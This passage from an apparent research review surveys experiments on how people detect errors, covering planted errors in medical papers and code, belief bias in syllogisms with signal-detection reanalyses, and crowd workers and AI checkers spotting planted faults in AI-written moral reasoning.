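Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers who received the paper with eight errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to provide fuller comments, but the editors never asked for them. She suspects that many other reviewers also decided to "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and get on with their work. A count of the errors she reported would give her three out of eight at best, even though she had reached the right verdict and knew there was more to say.

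This is a good objection, and Schroter and colleagues concede that it may apply to their trial too. The numbers also give it some support. Reviewers found about two of eight errors, two or three of nine, and three or four of ten. In another study, mentioned in an editorial summarized on the NHS page *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, finding about two. If people tend to stop after two or three complaints, the detection rate depends heavily on how many errors the experimenters planted.

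But stopping early only makes sense for a reviewer who has decided to reject the paper. A reviewer who recommends publication, with or without revision, has good reason to mention a major error. In the *BMJ* trial's control group, 24% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper and 26% did not recommend rejecting the third, although Schroter and colleagues considered all three papers bad enough to reject. These reviewers found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomization.

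Baxt and colleagues found the same pattern in more detail:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% |

Reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision reported fewer errors than those who rejected the paper. If early stopping were the main reason for the low counts, they should have reported more, so their low scores look like real misses. For the 117 who rejected the paper, 39% is a minimum, because some may have noticed many more errors than they reported.

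Planting only one error also tests the objection, because reviewers can't stop after finding the first few. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* did this with code, and only 21% of reviewers found the less familiar flaw on their first reading, a rate no better than that of the medical reviewers.

### Checklists and forms

If reviewers miss errors because they never look for them, making them look should help. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested this with an online form called COBPeer. Unlike the experiments above, theirs used faults that were already in the papers. They took 119 reports of randomized trials, as first submitted to 24 medical journals. Pairs of experienced reviewers decided whether each paper adequately reported eight things, such as how the trial assigned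 patients to treatments and what harms it found. They also checked whether the authors had switched the primary outcome, meaning that the main outcome in the paper was not the one registered in advance. Switching lets researchers choose whichever result came out best.

The form asked specific questions about each of the nine items. The 119 junior researchers who used it were mostly physicians, and none had ever reviewed a trial report for a journal. Each completed an online training module and then assessed one paper. Chauvin and colleagues compared their answers with the journal reviewers' reports on the same papers, combining all the reports on each paper (2.5 on average).

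On the eight reporting items, the juniors had a sensitivity of 86%, compared with 20% for usual peer review. Sensitivity is another name for the detection rate. Their specificity, the share of adequate items that they correctly left alone, was 61%, compared with 77%. The full counts, which include switched outcomes, show what these rates mean in practice:

| | Juniors with the form | Usual peer review |
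|---|---|---|
| Inadequate items flagged (of 421) | 352 (84%) | 80 (19%) |
| Adequate items wrongly flagged (of 650) | 241 (37%) | 131 (20%) |
| Share of all flags that were correct | 59% | 38% |

The last row follows from the first two, and its figure for usual peer review is poor. Of all 1,071 items, 39% were inadequate, so an item that the journals' reviewers complained about was no more likely than any other to be inadequate. Usual peer review classified an average of 5.03 of the nine items correctly, whereas a reviewer who never complained would have averaged 5.46.

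Nobody had asked the journals' reviewers to check these nine items, and a reviewer might reasonably want more detail than the experts considered essential, so this does not mean that they were guessing about science in general. On switched outcomes, which are less a matter of taste, they flagged only six papers and were right about four, missing 32 of the 36 papers that had one. The juniors caught 22 of the 36 and wrongly flagged 19 of the other 83 papers.

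The form worked very well for some items and badly for others. When asked whether the paper properly reported the trial's registration, the juniors caught 16 of 18 failures and wrongly flagged only five of 101 adequate papers. When asked about harms, they caught 69 of 71 failures but also wrongly flagged 44 of the 48 adequate papers.

Most of the form's questions were about whether information was present, and looking up a registration number is much easier than judging whether an analysis supports its conclusion. So the experiment shows that a form can get people to check for information, but not that it can get them to follow an argument. Gentler prompts may not do even that, since Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how complete the papers are.

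### Faults in programs

Programs allow a direct comparison between checking the reasoning and checking the results. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for faults in small programs. In one condition, participants did a thorough step check by reading the code using "stepwise abstraction". They worked out what each small piece did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compared that description with what the program was supposed to do. In another condition, called functional testing, they did a conclusion check by running the program on carefully chosen inputs and looking for wrong outputs.

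The professionals found more faults, and more per hour, by reading code than by testing it. The students did not get this advantage from reading. Code readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found, while functional testers were the least accurate. So skilled people can check a program's logic well when they have a method that requires it and a program short enough to finish, but reviewers at work seldom have either.

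The evidence on checklists resembles the evidence from medicine. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had graduate students look for faults in documents specifying what a program should do. Students with a general checklist did no better than those with no guidance. Students given a procedure for finding one particular class of fault detected about 35% more faults, and they were no worse than the rest at finding other kinds.

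Drawing reviewers' attention to a particular kind of mistake can also help when it is done unintentionally. Spadini and colleagues (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, showed some of their 85 participants an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. If the bug was of a type that reviewers don't normally think about, participants who saw the comment were more likely to find another bug of that type, and no less likely to find other bugs. If the bug was of a type they already looked for, the comment made no difference.

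Motivation alone seems to help less. In one earlier experiment listed in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 183 students each completed five code reviews. Some used a tool that turned reviewing into a game, but their reviews were no better. In another listed experiment, with 11 participants, a tool that showed how a change affected the rest of the program helped reviewers find more bugs and work quickly. With so few participants, this is only a hint that information about the program is more useful than encouragement.

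Most of these experiments cannot distinguish careful reviewers from suspicious ones. The experiment with human and AI labels in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) was better at this because it included both correct and incorrect proposed revisions. These were small fixes of the kind that code review websites let people approve with one click. Accepting an incorrect revision counted as "over-compliance" (a miss), and rejecting a correct one counted as "under-compliance" (a false alarm).

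Complexity led reviewers to miss more errors. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the label made a difference, or that complexity mattered more under one label than the other. They had predicted that reviewers under a heavier mental load would rely more on shortcuts and on whatever suggestion was in front of them. The result fits that prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that mistakes in complex code are harder to see, even for someone who checks every line. In either case, reviewers do worst on the code where they are most needed, because authors are also likely to make mistakes in complex code.

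### When experts disagree about the error

A planted error only works as a test if competent people agree that it is an error. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, found that experts can disagree even about a short argument in undergraduate calculus. Of the 109 research mathematicians they asked, about 27% said the argument was a valid proof and 73% said it was not.

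The argument is meant to show that the integral of 1/*x* is the natural logarithm of *x*. For any power *k* other than −1, the integral of *x*^*k* is *x*^(*k*+1)/(*k* + 1) plus a constant. With a suitable choice of constant, this becomes (*x*^(*k*+1) − 1)/(*k* + 1). As *k* approaches −1, *x*^*k* approaches 1/*x* and the expression for the integral approaches the logarithm of *x*. The conclusion and all the formulas are true, but the argument relies, without justification, on the limit of the integrals being the integral of the limit. This is true here but not in general, and a strict reader will want the author to say why.

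The mathematicians split on this argument, with 73% rejecting it and 27% accepting it. An answer key that listed the argument as sound would count the 73% as false alarms, and one that listed it as faulty would count the 27% as missed errors, but neither label would be fair. When the researchers showed those who had accepted the argument an objection that other mathematicians had raised, most did not change their minds, which suggests they had judged the gap unimportant, not overlooked it. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which looks more like a difference in standards than in care.

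Some of the errors in the medical experiments may be open to the same dispute. A reviewer could notice that a paper gives a weak reason for doing the study but not think this worth mentioning in the report, and that would count as a miss. The problem is smaller for an error like the false statement about prime divisors in Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study, because a single counterexample disproves it. Chauvin and colleagues tested their answer key by asking the experts to look again at all 372 items that either group of reviewers had wrongly flagged. The experts changed their minds about only eight, so their standard was at least stable, although these were the same experts who had set it.

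### Errors are rarer in ordinary work

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Although the tools were no harder to see when they were rarer, people missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

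Part of the explanation is that it's reasonable to demand stronger evidence for something rare. Suppose a share *p* of items contain an error, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A reviewer should then report an error only when what they see is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely in a faulty item as in a sound one. When half of the items are faulty, this threshold is 1, so any evidence in favor of an error is enough. When one in a hundred is faulty, the threshold is 99, so a reviewer will rightly ignore many faint suspicions, including some that are correct. Boredom can cause more misses, because people who rarely find anything also tend to give up on each search sooner.

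Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays from women with cancer and 50 from women without it into the normal workload of a screening clinic over several months. Cancer is rare in screening, so the clinic's radiologists had little reason to expect it in any particular image. They missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in an experiment where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

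Most planted-error studies resemble that second condition. Schroter and colleagues put 14 errors in every paper and told reviewers that the papers were part of a study, a warning that reviewers of real submissions don't get. They acknowledged that *BMJ* reviewers would not usually see papers this poor. Some participants searched for the papers online and found that they came from published articles. A few of these assumed that the papers must be good, but others realized that someone had deliberately corrupted them and looked harder.

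Planted-error studies may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. But nobody has shown that the prevalence effect is as large for reading an argument as for searching a picture, and reviewers who stop after three fatal flaws lower the measured detection rate. The rate of about 30% in the *BMJ* trial could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in normal peer review. A better test would follow the radiology study and slip single errors into ordinary work, about as often as errors normally occur, without telling reviewers when to expect them.

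## Experiments that change the conclusion and keep the argument

Studies that plant errors show how many mistakes reviewers miss, but not why. One possible reason is that people check an argument's reasoning less closely when they like its conclusion. Psychologists test this with arguments that have the same logical form but differ in whether the conclusion is believable. Someone who judged only the reasoning would give them all the same verdict. People accept more of the arguments with believable conclusions, a tendency called belief bias.

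### Cigarettes and addictive things

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran the best-known experiments of this kind, with 120 undergraduates. They used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories of things. The students had to assume that the premises were true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. One set of four looked like this, with "cheap" in place of the original "inexpensive":

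| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

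The two valid arguments work the same way. In the believable one, the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes, because no cigarettes are cheap. The invalid argument below it ends in the same true statement, but its premises don't establish it. If cheap cigarettes existed but weren't addictive, and expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises would be true but the conclusion would be false, because every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

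Each student judged all four types of argument, on different topics. These are the percentages that they accepted as valid, with an average weighted by the number of students:

| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
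| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

Whether an argument was valid made more difference to students when its conclusion was unbelievable. They accepted 56% of the valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions and 10% of the invalid ones, a gap of 46 points. For believable conclusions, the gap was only 18 points. The most worrying result for anyone who relies on reviewers is that students accepted 71% of the invalid arguments for conclusions they already believed.

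Changes to the task made little difference to the result. Most of the students read the premises in a short prose passage, but a group that saw only the premises gave similar answers, as did a group that didn't have to explain its reasoning. In the third experiment, the instructions told students to answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed from the premises, and repeated this at the end. The students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

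Forty-eight of the students thought aloud while they worked, which gives some idea of what they were checking. In about 40% of these recordings, the student mentioned the conclusion but neither premise. In about 26%, the student started from a premise and went on to the conclusion, as someone doing a step check would. Students who started from a premise still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 73% for students who mentioned only the conclusion. Students may think about a premise without mentioning it. Those who mentioned only the conclusion probably didn't ignore the premises entirely, because they were a little more likely to accept a believable argument when it was valid (86%).

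### How belief might affect the verdict

Evans and colleagues considered an explanation now called selective scrutiny, in which readers check the conclusion first. If they believe it, they accept the argument without examining it, and if they don't, they go back to the premises. The first experiment fits this explanation well, since students accepted 92% of the believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. The other two fit less well, because even when students believed the conclusion, they accepted valid arguments 20 to 24 percentage points more often than invalid ones. Some of them must have been checking the reasoning.

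*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, compares selective scrutiny with a rival account called misinterpreted necessity. In this account, people check the reasoning first. If they find that the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out, they should reject the argument. Instead, they go by whether they believe the conclusion, because they don't understand that it must follow necessarily. All the invalid conclusions in the 1983 experiments were possible but unproven, so the account explains why students accepted 71% of the believable ones and 10% of the unbelievable ones. It explains the results for valid arguments less well. Their premises prove the conclusion, yet students accepted 89% of them when the conclusion was believable and only 56% when it was not.

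Mental-model theory describes the checking in more detail. Readers imagine a situation in which the premises are true and see whether the conclusion is true there too. For the invalid argument about addictive things, they might picture cheap cigarettes that aren't addictive, expensive ones that are, and heroin. The conclusion is true in this situation because heroin is addictive and isn't a cigarette. Readers who find the conclusion believable stop there, while the others try to imagine another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. No such situation exists for a valid argument, so the theory doesn't by itself explain why students rejected 44% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

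Stupple and Ball (2008) describe one explanation, the selective processing model, in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*. In this model, people by default accept conclusions they believe and reject those they don't. Some go no further, which explains why they reject valid arguments whose conclusions they don't believe. Others analyze the argument but imagine only one situation that fits the premises. If they believe the conclusion, they look for a situation that confirms it, and if they don't, they look for one that refutes it. When the premises leave the conclusion open, both kinds of situation exist, so people can find the kind they look for.

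This possibility is more troubling for oversight than selective scrutiny. If reviewers skip the argument when they agree with the conclusion, requiring them to read it may be enough. But a reviewer who reads every step while trying to interpret each one as valid can still miss the error.

The materials may also explain part of the pattern. Raters put the "true" conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the "false" ones only about a point below the middle. Belief may therefore have raised students' acceptance more than disbelief lowered it. Stupple and Ball later used conclusions that were true or false by definition, such as "some cats are not animals". In their easier problems, the gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments was still only 5 points for believable conclusions, compared with 36 for unbelievable ones.

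### How long readers look

If selective scrutiny were right, people would spend longer on the premises when they found the conclusion unbelievable. Stupple and Ball tested this with 48 undergraduates, who each judged 16 syllogisms on a computer. The screen hid each premise and the conclusion until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could time how long each part was visible.

The students spent about as long on the premises whether or not the conclusion was believable. Stupple and Ball interpret this cautiously, since a study of 48 people could miss a modest difference. The more informative finding is that students spent longer on the premises when belief and logic conflicted. For example, when the conclusion was believable, they looked at the premises for longer if the argument was invalid. Stupple and Ball think that people form one judgment from belief and another from logic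 at the same time, and need extra time when the two disagree.

The students seem to have sensed that something was wrong with many of the invalid arguments they agreed with, but they still accepted 71% of the easier ones and 61% of the harder ones.

In two earlier studies, people spent more time on arguments with believable conclusions, which also counts against selective scrutiny, though neither study is conclusive. Ball and colleagues tracked readers' eyes in 2006, but Stupple and Ball point out that the valid and invalid arguments in that experiment always had differently arranged premises, which could have affected reading times. Thompson and colleagues recorded only the total time for each problem.

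*Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning* adds physical evidence that people notice when belief and logic conflict. The conflict affected how often their eyes moved between parts of the problem and how wide their pupils were, even when they went on to give the answer that matched their beliefs.

Averages hide large differences between people. In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) divided participants into three groups by how logical their answers were. The least logical group answered quickly and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Is Logical Isn't Always True*, took the same time over every type of problem. The most logical group was slower, especially on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. These arguments are the easiest to accept by mistake, and this group did better on them. But the study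 doesn't show that slowing the others down would have made them more logical, because the groups may have differed in ability as well as effort.

### Worse reasoning or a lower bar

For almost 30 years, psychologists took the 1983 pattern to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. In *When more data steer us wrong*, Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2014) argue that this was a mistake. Drawing on experiments they published in 2010, they say a believable conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

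Their case rests on signal detection theory. Suppose each argument seems more or less strong to the reader, who answers "valid" whenever that apparent strength is above some threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average than invalid ones, but the two kinds overlap in apparent strength. The reader's ability to tell them apart, called sensitivity, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reader can raise or lower the threshold without changing sensitivity.

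Lowering the threshold for accepting an argument can shrink the gap between acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments, even if the reader reasons just as well. For example, a reader with a sensitivity of 1 who accepts 50% of invalid arguments will accept 84% of valid ones, a gap of 34 points. If the same reader becomes lenient enough to accept 90% of invalid arguments, they will accept 99% of valid ones, and the gap falls to 9 points because acceptance rates can't exceed 100%.

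Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, found a similar problem in another common comparison. Researchers often report that people are more accurate when belief and logic agree than when they conflict. In the first 1983 experiment, students were right 92% of the time when the two agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted. By algebra, that 65-point difference exactly equals the difference between the average acceptance rates for believable and unbelievable conclusions, so it adds nothing to the known result that students accepted believable conclusions more often.

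Rotello and Heit also show that a difference like this can appear without any beliefs about the subject matter. In one of the 2010 experiments, people judged abstract syllogisms, half of them valid. The researchers told one group that 85% were valid and another that 15% were. When Rotello and Heit scored the first group's problems as if they were believable and the second group's as if they were unbelievable, they got accuracies of 74% and 44%. Telling reviewers that most of the work is sound could therefore affect their verdicts in much the same way as if they agreed with its conclusions.

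To estimate sensitivity from acceptance rates, we convert each rate to its position *z* on a standard normal curve and subtract the invalid rate's position from the valid one's. With the combined 1983 rates:

- Believable conclusions: *z*(0.89) − *z*(0.71) = 1.227 − 0.553 = 0.67
- Unbelievable conclusions: *z*(0.56) − *z*(0.10) = 0.151 + 1.282 = 1.43

This seems to support the older view, since sensitivity is about twice as high for unbelievable conclusions. But in the newer data, from the second 2010 experiment, the difference is smaller. People accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when they were unbelievable. The gaps are 25 and 36 points, but the sensitivities are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.94.

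Rotello and colleagues would not rely on this simple calculation either, because it assumes that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in apparent strength. They tested the assumption by asking people how confident they were in each answer. Counting only the confident "valid" answers is like setting a high threshold, and adding the hesitant ones is like lowering it. The resulting curve suggested that valid arguments vary more. If so, the simple formula overstates the sensitivity of strict readers and understates that of lenient ones. The 1983 students were strict with unbelievable conclusions and lenient with believable ones. All four of the 1983 rates fit a single level of sensitivity if valid arguments vary about 1.7 times as much as invalid ones, but four rates are too few to test the assumption. Rotello and colleagues found that believability had no effect on sensitivity in their own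 data when they used a measure that allowed for the unequal variation.

Critics who reanalyzed the old and new data disagreed. They argued that when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", the two acceptance rates rise together in a straight line, not a curve, which removes a main reason for abandoning the older analysis. They also found that the 2010 data were consistent with misinterpreted necessity, and concluded that belief does more than shift people's willingness to say "valid".

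A later meta-analysis combined 22 experiments with confidence ratings, covering 993 people, and modeled each person separately. Averaging across people can distort the result. Suppose two readers both have a sensitivity of 1, but a strict one accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, while a lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Their average rates give a sensitivity of 0.76. Once the analysis allowed for differences between people, valid arguments no longer seemed to vary more than invalid ones. Even so, the meta-analysis found no overall difference in sensitivity between believable and unbelievable conclusions. So the 2010 conclusion seems to have been right on average, though partly for the wrong reasons. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) reached the same conclusion with a different signal-detection model.

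However, belief may not affect everyone in the average the same way. In one of the 22 experiments, 182 participants had also answered three trick questions that measure how readily people think past an intuitive answer. Those who got at least one right had a sensitivity of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, which would mean judging about 75% and 68% of the arguments correctly if they had been equally ready to say "valid" and "invalid". Those who got none right had a sensitivity of about 0.5 for both. *The SDT model of belief bias*, by Trippas, Handley and Verde, likewise found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. Belief may most impair the reasoning of people who otherwise reason well, perhaps because the others have little accuracy to lose.

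A reader who accepts 71% of bad arguments for agreeable conclusions misses the same number of errors whether the cause is a low threshold or poor reasoning, but the remedy depends on the cause. If only the threshold has moved, reviewers could catch more errors by asking for stronger evidence when they agree with the conclusion, though they would also reject more sound arguments. If their ability to see errors has fallen, they need a better way of checking. A lower threshold could mean that readers knowingly accept weaker arguments for conclusions they believe, but the data would look the same if a believable conclusion made every argument for it feel stronger.

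### Reviewers who see a different result

Evans and colleagues compared selective scrutiny to a 1979 finding by Lord, Lepper and Ross. People took a study at face value when they agreed with its result, but criticized the methods of a study that contradicted their views. Journals ask reviewers to judge methods by the same standard whether or not they agree with the result.

In a 2010 experiment, Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals review a report of a randomized trial. The European Association of Science Editors summarizes the experiment in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*. The report had two versions, which differed only in whether the main finding was a positive result or no difference between the treatments. The reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version for publication, and they detected more errors in the version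 with no difference. They also gave higher scores to the methods of the positive version, although the methods sections were identical.

In a planted-error experiment, Baxt and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had reported more of its errors than those who recommended accepting it. Finding errors may have led reviewers to reject the paper, but reviewers who disliked it for other reasons may also have looked harder for errors. Emerson's experiment varied the result while keeping the methods the same, so it shows that a paper's conclusion can affect how many errors reviewers report.

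The experiment does not show how the conclusion affected the reviews. Reviewers of the positive version may have read it less carefully, or they may have noticed the same problems and thought fewer of them worth mentioning. Some of the gap between the reviews could be reasonable, because a trial that finds no difference may just have had too few patients to detect one, which gives a reviewer more reason to criticize its size. But a reviewer who considers a small sample a flaw in the methods should see that flaw in both versions, since they have the same number of patients.

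The experiment shows that results affect how experts judge methods, but it doesn't show that agreement with the result is the reason. The reviewers might have found the positive result more interesting rather than more believable, or thought the journal was more likely to want it.

An author's name can have a similar effect. Mathematicians rated an argument that was not a proof more highly when it was attributed to Littlewood. But they rated only that one argument, so we can't tell whether a famous name makes them worse at separating good arguments from bad ones or just more generous to both.

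### From syllogisms to long arguments

The students in the 1983 experiments had no experience with problems like these, and a mathematician is unlikely to be fooled by a two-premise argument about cigarettes. Experts can also reject a bad argument for something they know to be true. Most of the mathematicians who judged the short calculus argument about the logarithm rejected it, even though its conclusion is a standard result. But nobody gave them a matching argument with a false conclusion, so we don't know whether believing the conclusion made them more lenient.

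Longer arguments could well make the bias worse. When Stupple and Ball made their syllogisms harder by rearranging the terms, the gap between the acceptance rates for believable and unbelievable conclusions grew from 20 points to 32. A reviewer of a long proof has more steps to follow and more chances to fall back on whether the result seems right. Still, a harder syllogism is very different from a 50-page proof, and the experiments with real papers haven't measured how the effect changes with length.

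Experts also have a good reason to pay attention to conclusions. The students had to assume the premises were true, but a referee doesn't have to, so a surprising conclusion is a reason to look for a mistake. The mathematicians Andersen interviewed looked for mistakes when a conclusion surprised them.

Suppose a referee receives 50 sound arguments and 50 faulty ones, and 45 of the sound ones and 35 of the faulty ones reach plausible conclusions. Of the 20 arguments with implausible conclusions, 15 are faulty, so the referee is right to start with those. But a referee who checks only those will miss 35 of the 50 faulty arguments, or 70%.

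## Experiments on people reading AI-written reasoning

An AI system that shows its reasoning usually shows an answer too, so a reader can judge the answer and pay little attention to the steps. Several research groups have planted errors in AI-written reasoning to test how well people notice them, much as medical journals planted errors in papers. Another group gave people AI reasoning to help with a difficult test and measured whether their answers improved.

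### Errors in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 American crowd workers and gave each one case to judge. The worker saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The worker first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgments.

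The researchers began with reasoning that an AI model and two human annotators had checked for errors. They left some of it unchanged and planted one of three faults in the rest. For example, a model might conclude that a woman taking an umbrella from the stand by a café door is stealing it. An omission would remove the step establishing that the umbrella belongs to someone else. A contradiction would change that step to say the umbrella is hers, but keep the conclusion that she is stealing it. A hallucination would add a detail found in neither the picture nor the description, such as a sign warning against theft.

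| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The workers were clearly reading the reasoning, since they reported errors far more often when it contained a contradiction or an invented detail. But about a third missed these faults, even though the text was short and they had just been asked to look for a fault. Most workers missed the omissions.

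These rates also slightly overstate how many workers found the real errors. The workers only answered yes or no, so some who said yes may have been objecting to a correct step. If 15.5% of people would report an error in any piece of reasoning, only about 28% of the workers who read reasoning with an omission noticed the omission.

### Does agreeing with the verdict make people less careful?

Workers who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error (−0.29). These findings do not show that agreement causes people to pay less attention. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, though earlier they say that people who agree with a model are less likely to examine its reasoning.

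The causation could easily run the other way. The workers answered the question about errors first, and someone who has just found an error has a good reason to disagree with the verdict. Among workers who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their agreement 3.30 on average, compared with 4.08 for those who did not. The type of fault could also affect both answers. A contradiction that is easy to notice also makes the verdict look unsupported, so it would produce a negative correlation even if agreement had no effect on how carefully the workers read.

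A better test is to change the verdict. Park and colleagues took their cases from a collection in which people had already labeled each behavior acceptable or unacceptable. They made one version of each case in which the model's verdict matched the label and another in which it did not. Workers who read sound reasoning gave an average agreement of 5.86 when the verdict matched and 2.54 when it did not. These are the shares who reported an error:

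| Reasoning | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Workers reported more errors of every kind when most people would reject the verdict, and they also complained more about sound reasoning. For contradictions, for example, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate was 51 points when the verdict matched the label and 55 points when it did not. So workers do not seem to have become much better at telling good reasoning from bad when they disliked the verdict. They mostly became more willing to say that something was wrong. Many of the experiments on belief bias found a similar pattern.

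Some of the 27% may also have been right. A reader who is sure that a verdict is wrong can infer that the argument for it contains a mistake. Two annotators had found no fault in this reasoning, but moral arguments depend on how much weight each consideration gets, and the annotators may have been too lenient.

When the verdict looked right (left-hand column), 45% of workers missed a contradiction, compared with 18% when it looked wrong. This is worrying for oversight because a reviewer of a mostly reliable AI system will usually see answers that seem right.

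### Missing steps

Omissions are harder to notice than the other faults. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing a sentence with the picture. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument needs and then notice that it is missing.

Not every gap in an argument is a mistake, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. A worker who thought it obvious that the umbrella belonged to someone else might reasonably have accepted an argument that didn't say so. The researchers tried to remove steps that the verdict depended on, and annotators confirmed the intended fault in nearly all of a sample, but people can disagree about whether a step is too obvious to mention. The 39.4% therefore probably includes both real misses and cases where workers applied a different standard.

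Greiffenhagen found that mathematical referees, by contrast, often ask authors to fill gaps. Referees notice a gap when they can't get from one line to the next. Someone reading about an everyday situation can fill in a missing step without realizing it, because they already know how such situations work.

AI models have the same weakness. Park and colleagues asked six models to find the planted faults, and each model found omissions the hardest. The instructions made a large difference:

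| Instruction to the AI checker | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Look for these three kinds of fault, with definitions | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Check especially for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the faults raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without causing more false alarms. With the more pointed instruction, the checker found a few more omissions but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. The human workers had received only the general question. A definition might have helped them too, as the instruction to focus on security helped code reviewers, but Park and colleagues did not test this on people. They note that the approach is limited because whoever writes the instructions must already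 suspect the kind of error that occurs.

Omissions also seem to be common. The researchers had the six models explain their verdicts on other cases, then used GPT-5.2 to look for faults in the explanations. Omissions were the most frequent fault it found, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2 on 92% of a sample.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded by adding words such as "might" and "possibly" to some versions, and "definitely" and "without doubt" to others. Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hesitant versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, but trust barely changed.

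Confident wording made people less likely to report a problem, which matters to an overseer, but these percentages do not show that it made them worse at recognizing bad reasoning. The percentages average 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning, so they seem to include the sound reasoning too. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports.

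In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model's stated confidence affects how often people accept its answers. They showed 68 people the model's answers to six factual questions, each with a short explanation, and asked whether they accepted the answer. Half of the explanations contained a planted error. Some explanations ended with a sentence saying the model was sure of its reasoning, some with a sentence saying it was unsure, and the rest with neither. Participants accepted 96% of the answers with the confident ending, 84% with the doubtful ending and 91% with neither.

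In this experiment the confident sentence also increased trust in the AI system. The result may differ from Park and colleagues' because each participant saw all three kinds of ending and could compare them, while each worker in their study saw one case in one tone. A sentence about the model's certainty is also much easier to notice than an occasional "definitely".

Participants accepted 94% of the answers with a correct explanation and 86% of those with a faulty one. This small difference does not show that people ignore bad reasoning, because the planted errors did not change the answers. In one example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The faulty explanation places Miami in California, then says it is on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. A participant who notices the mistake should still accept the answer.

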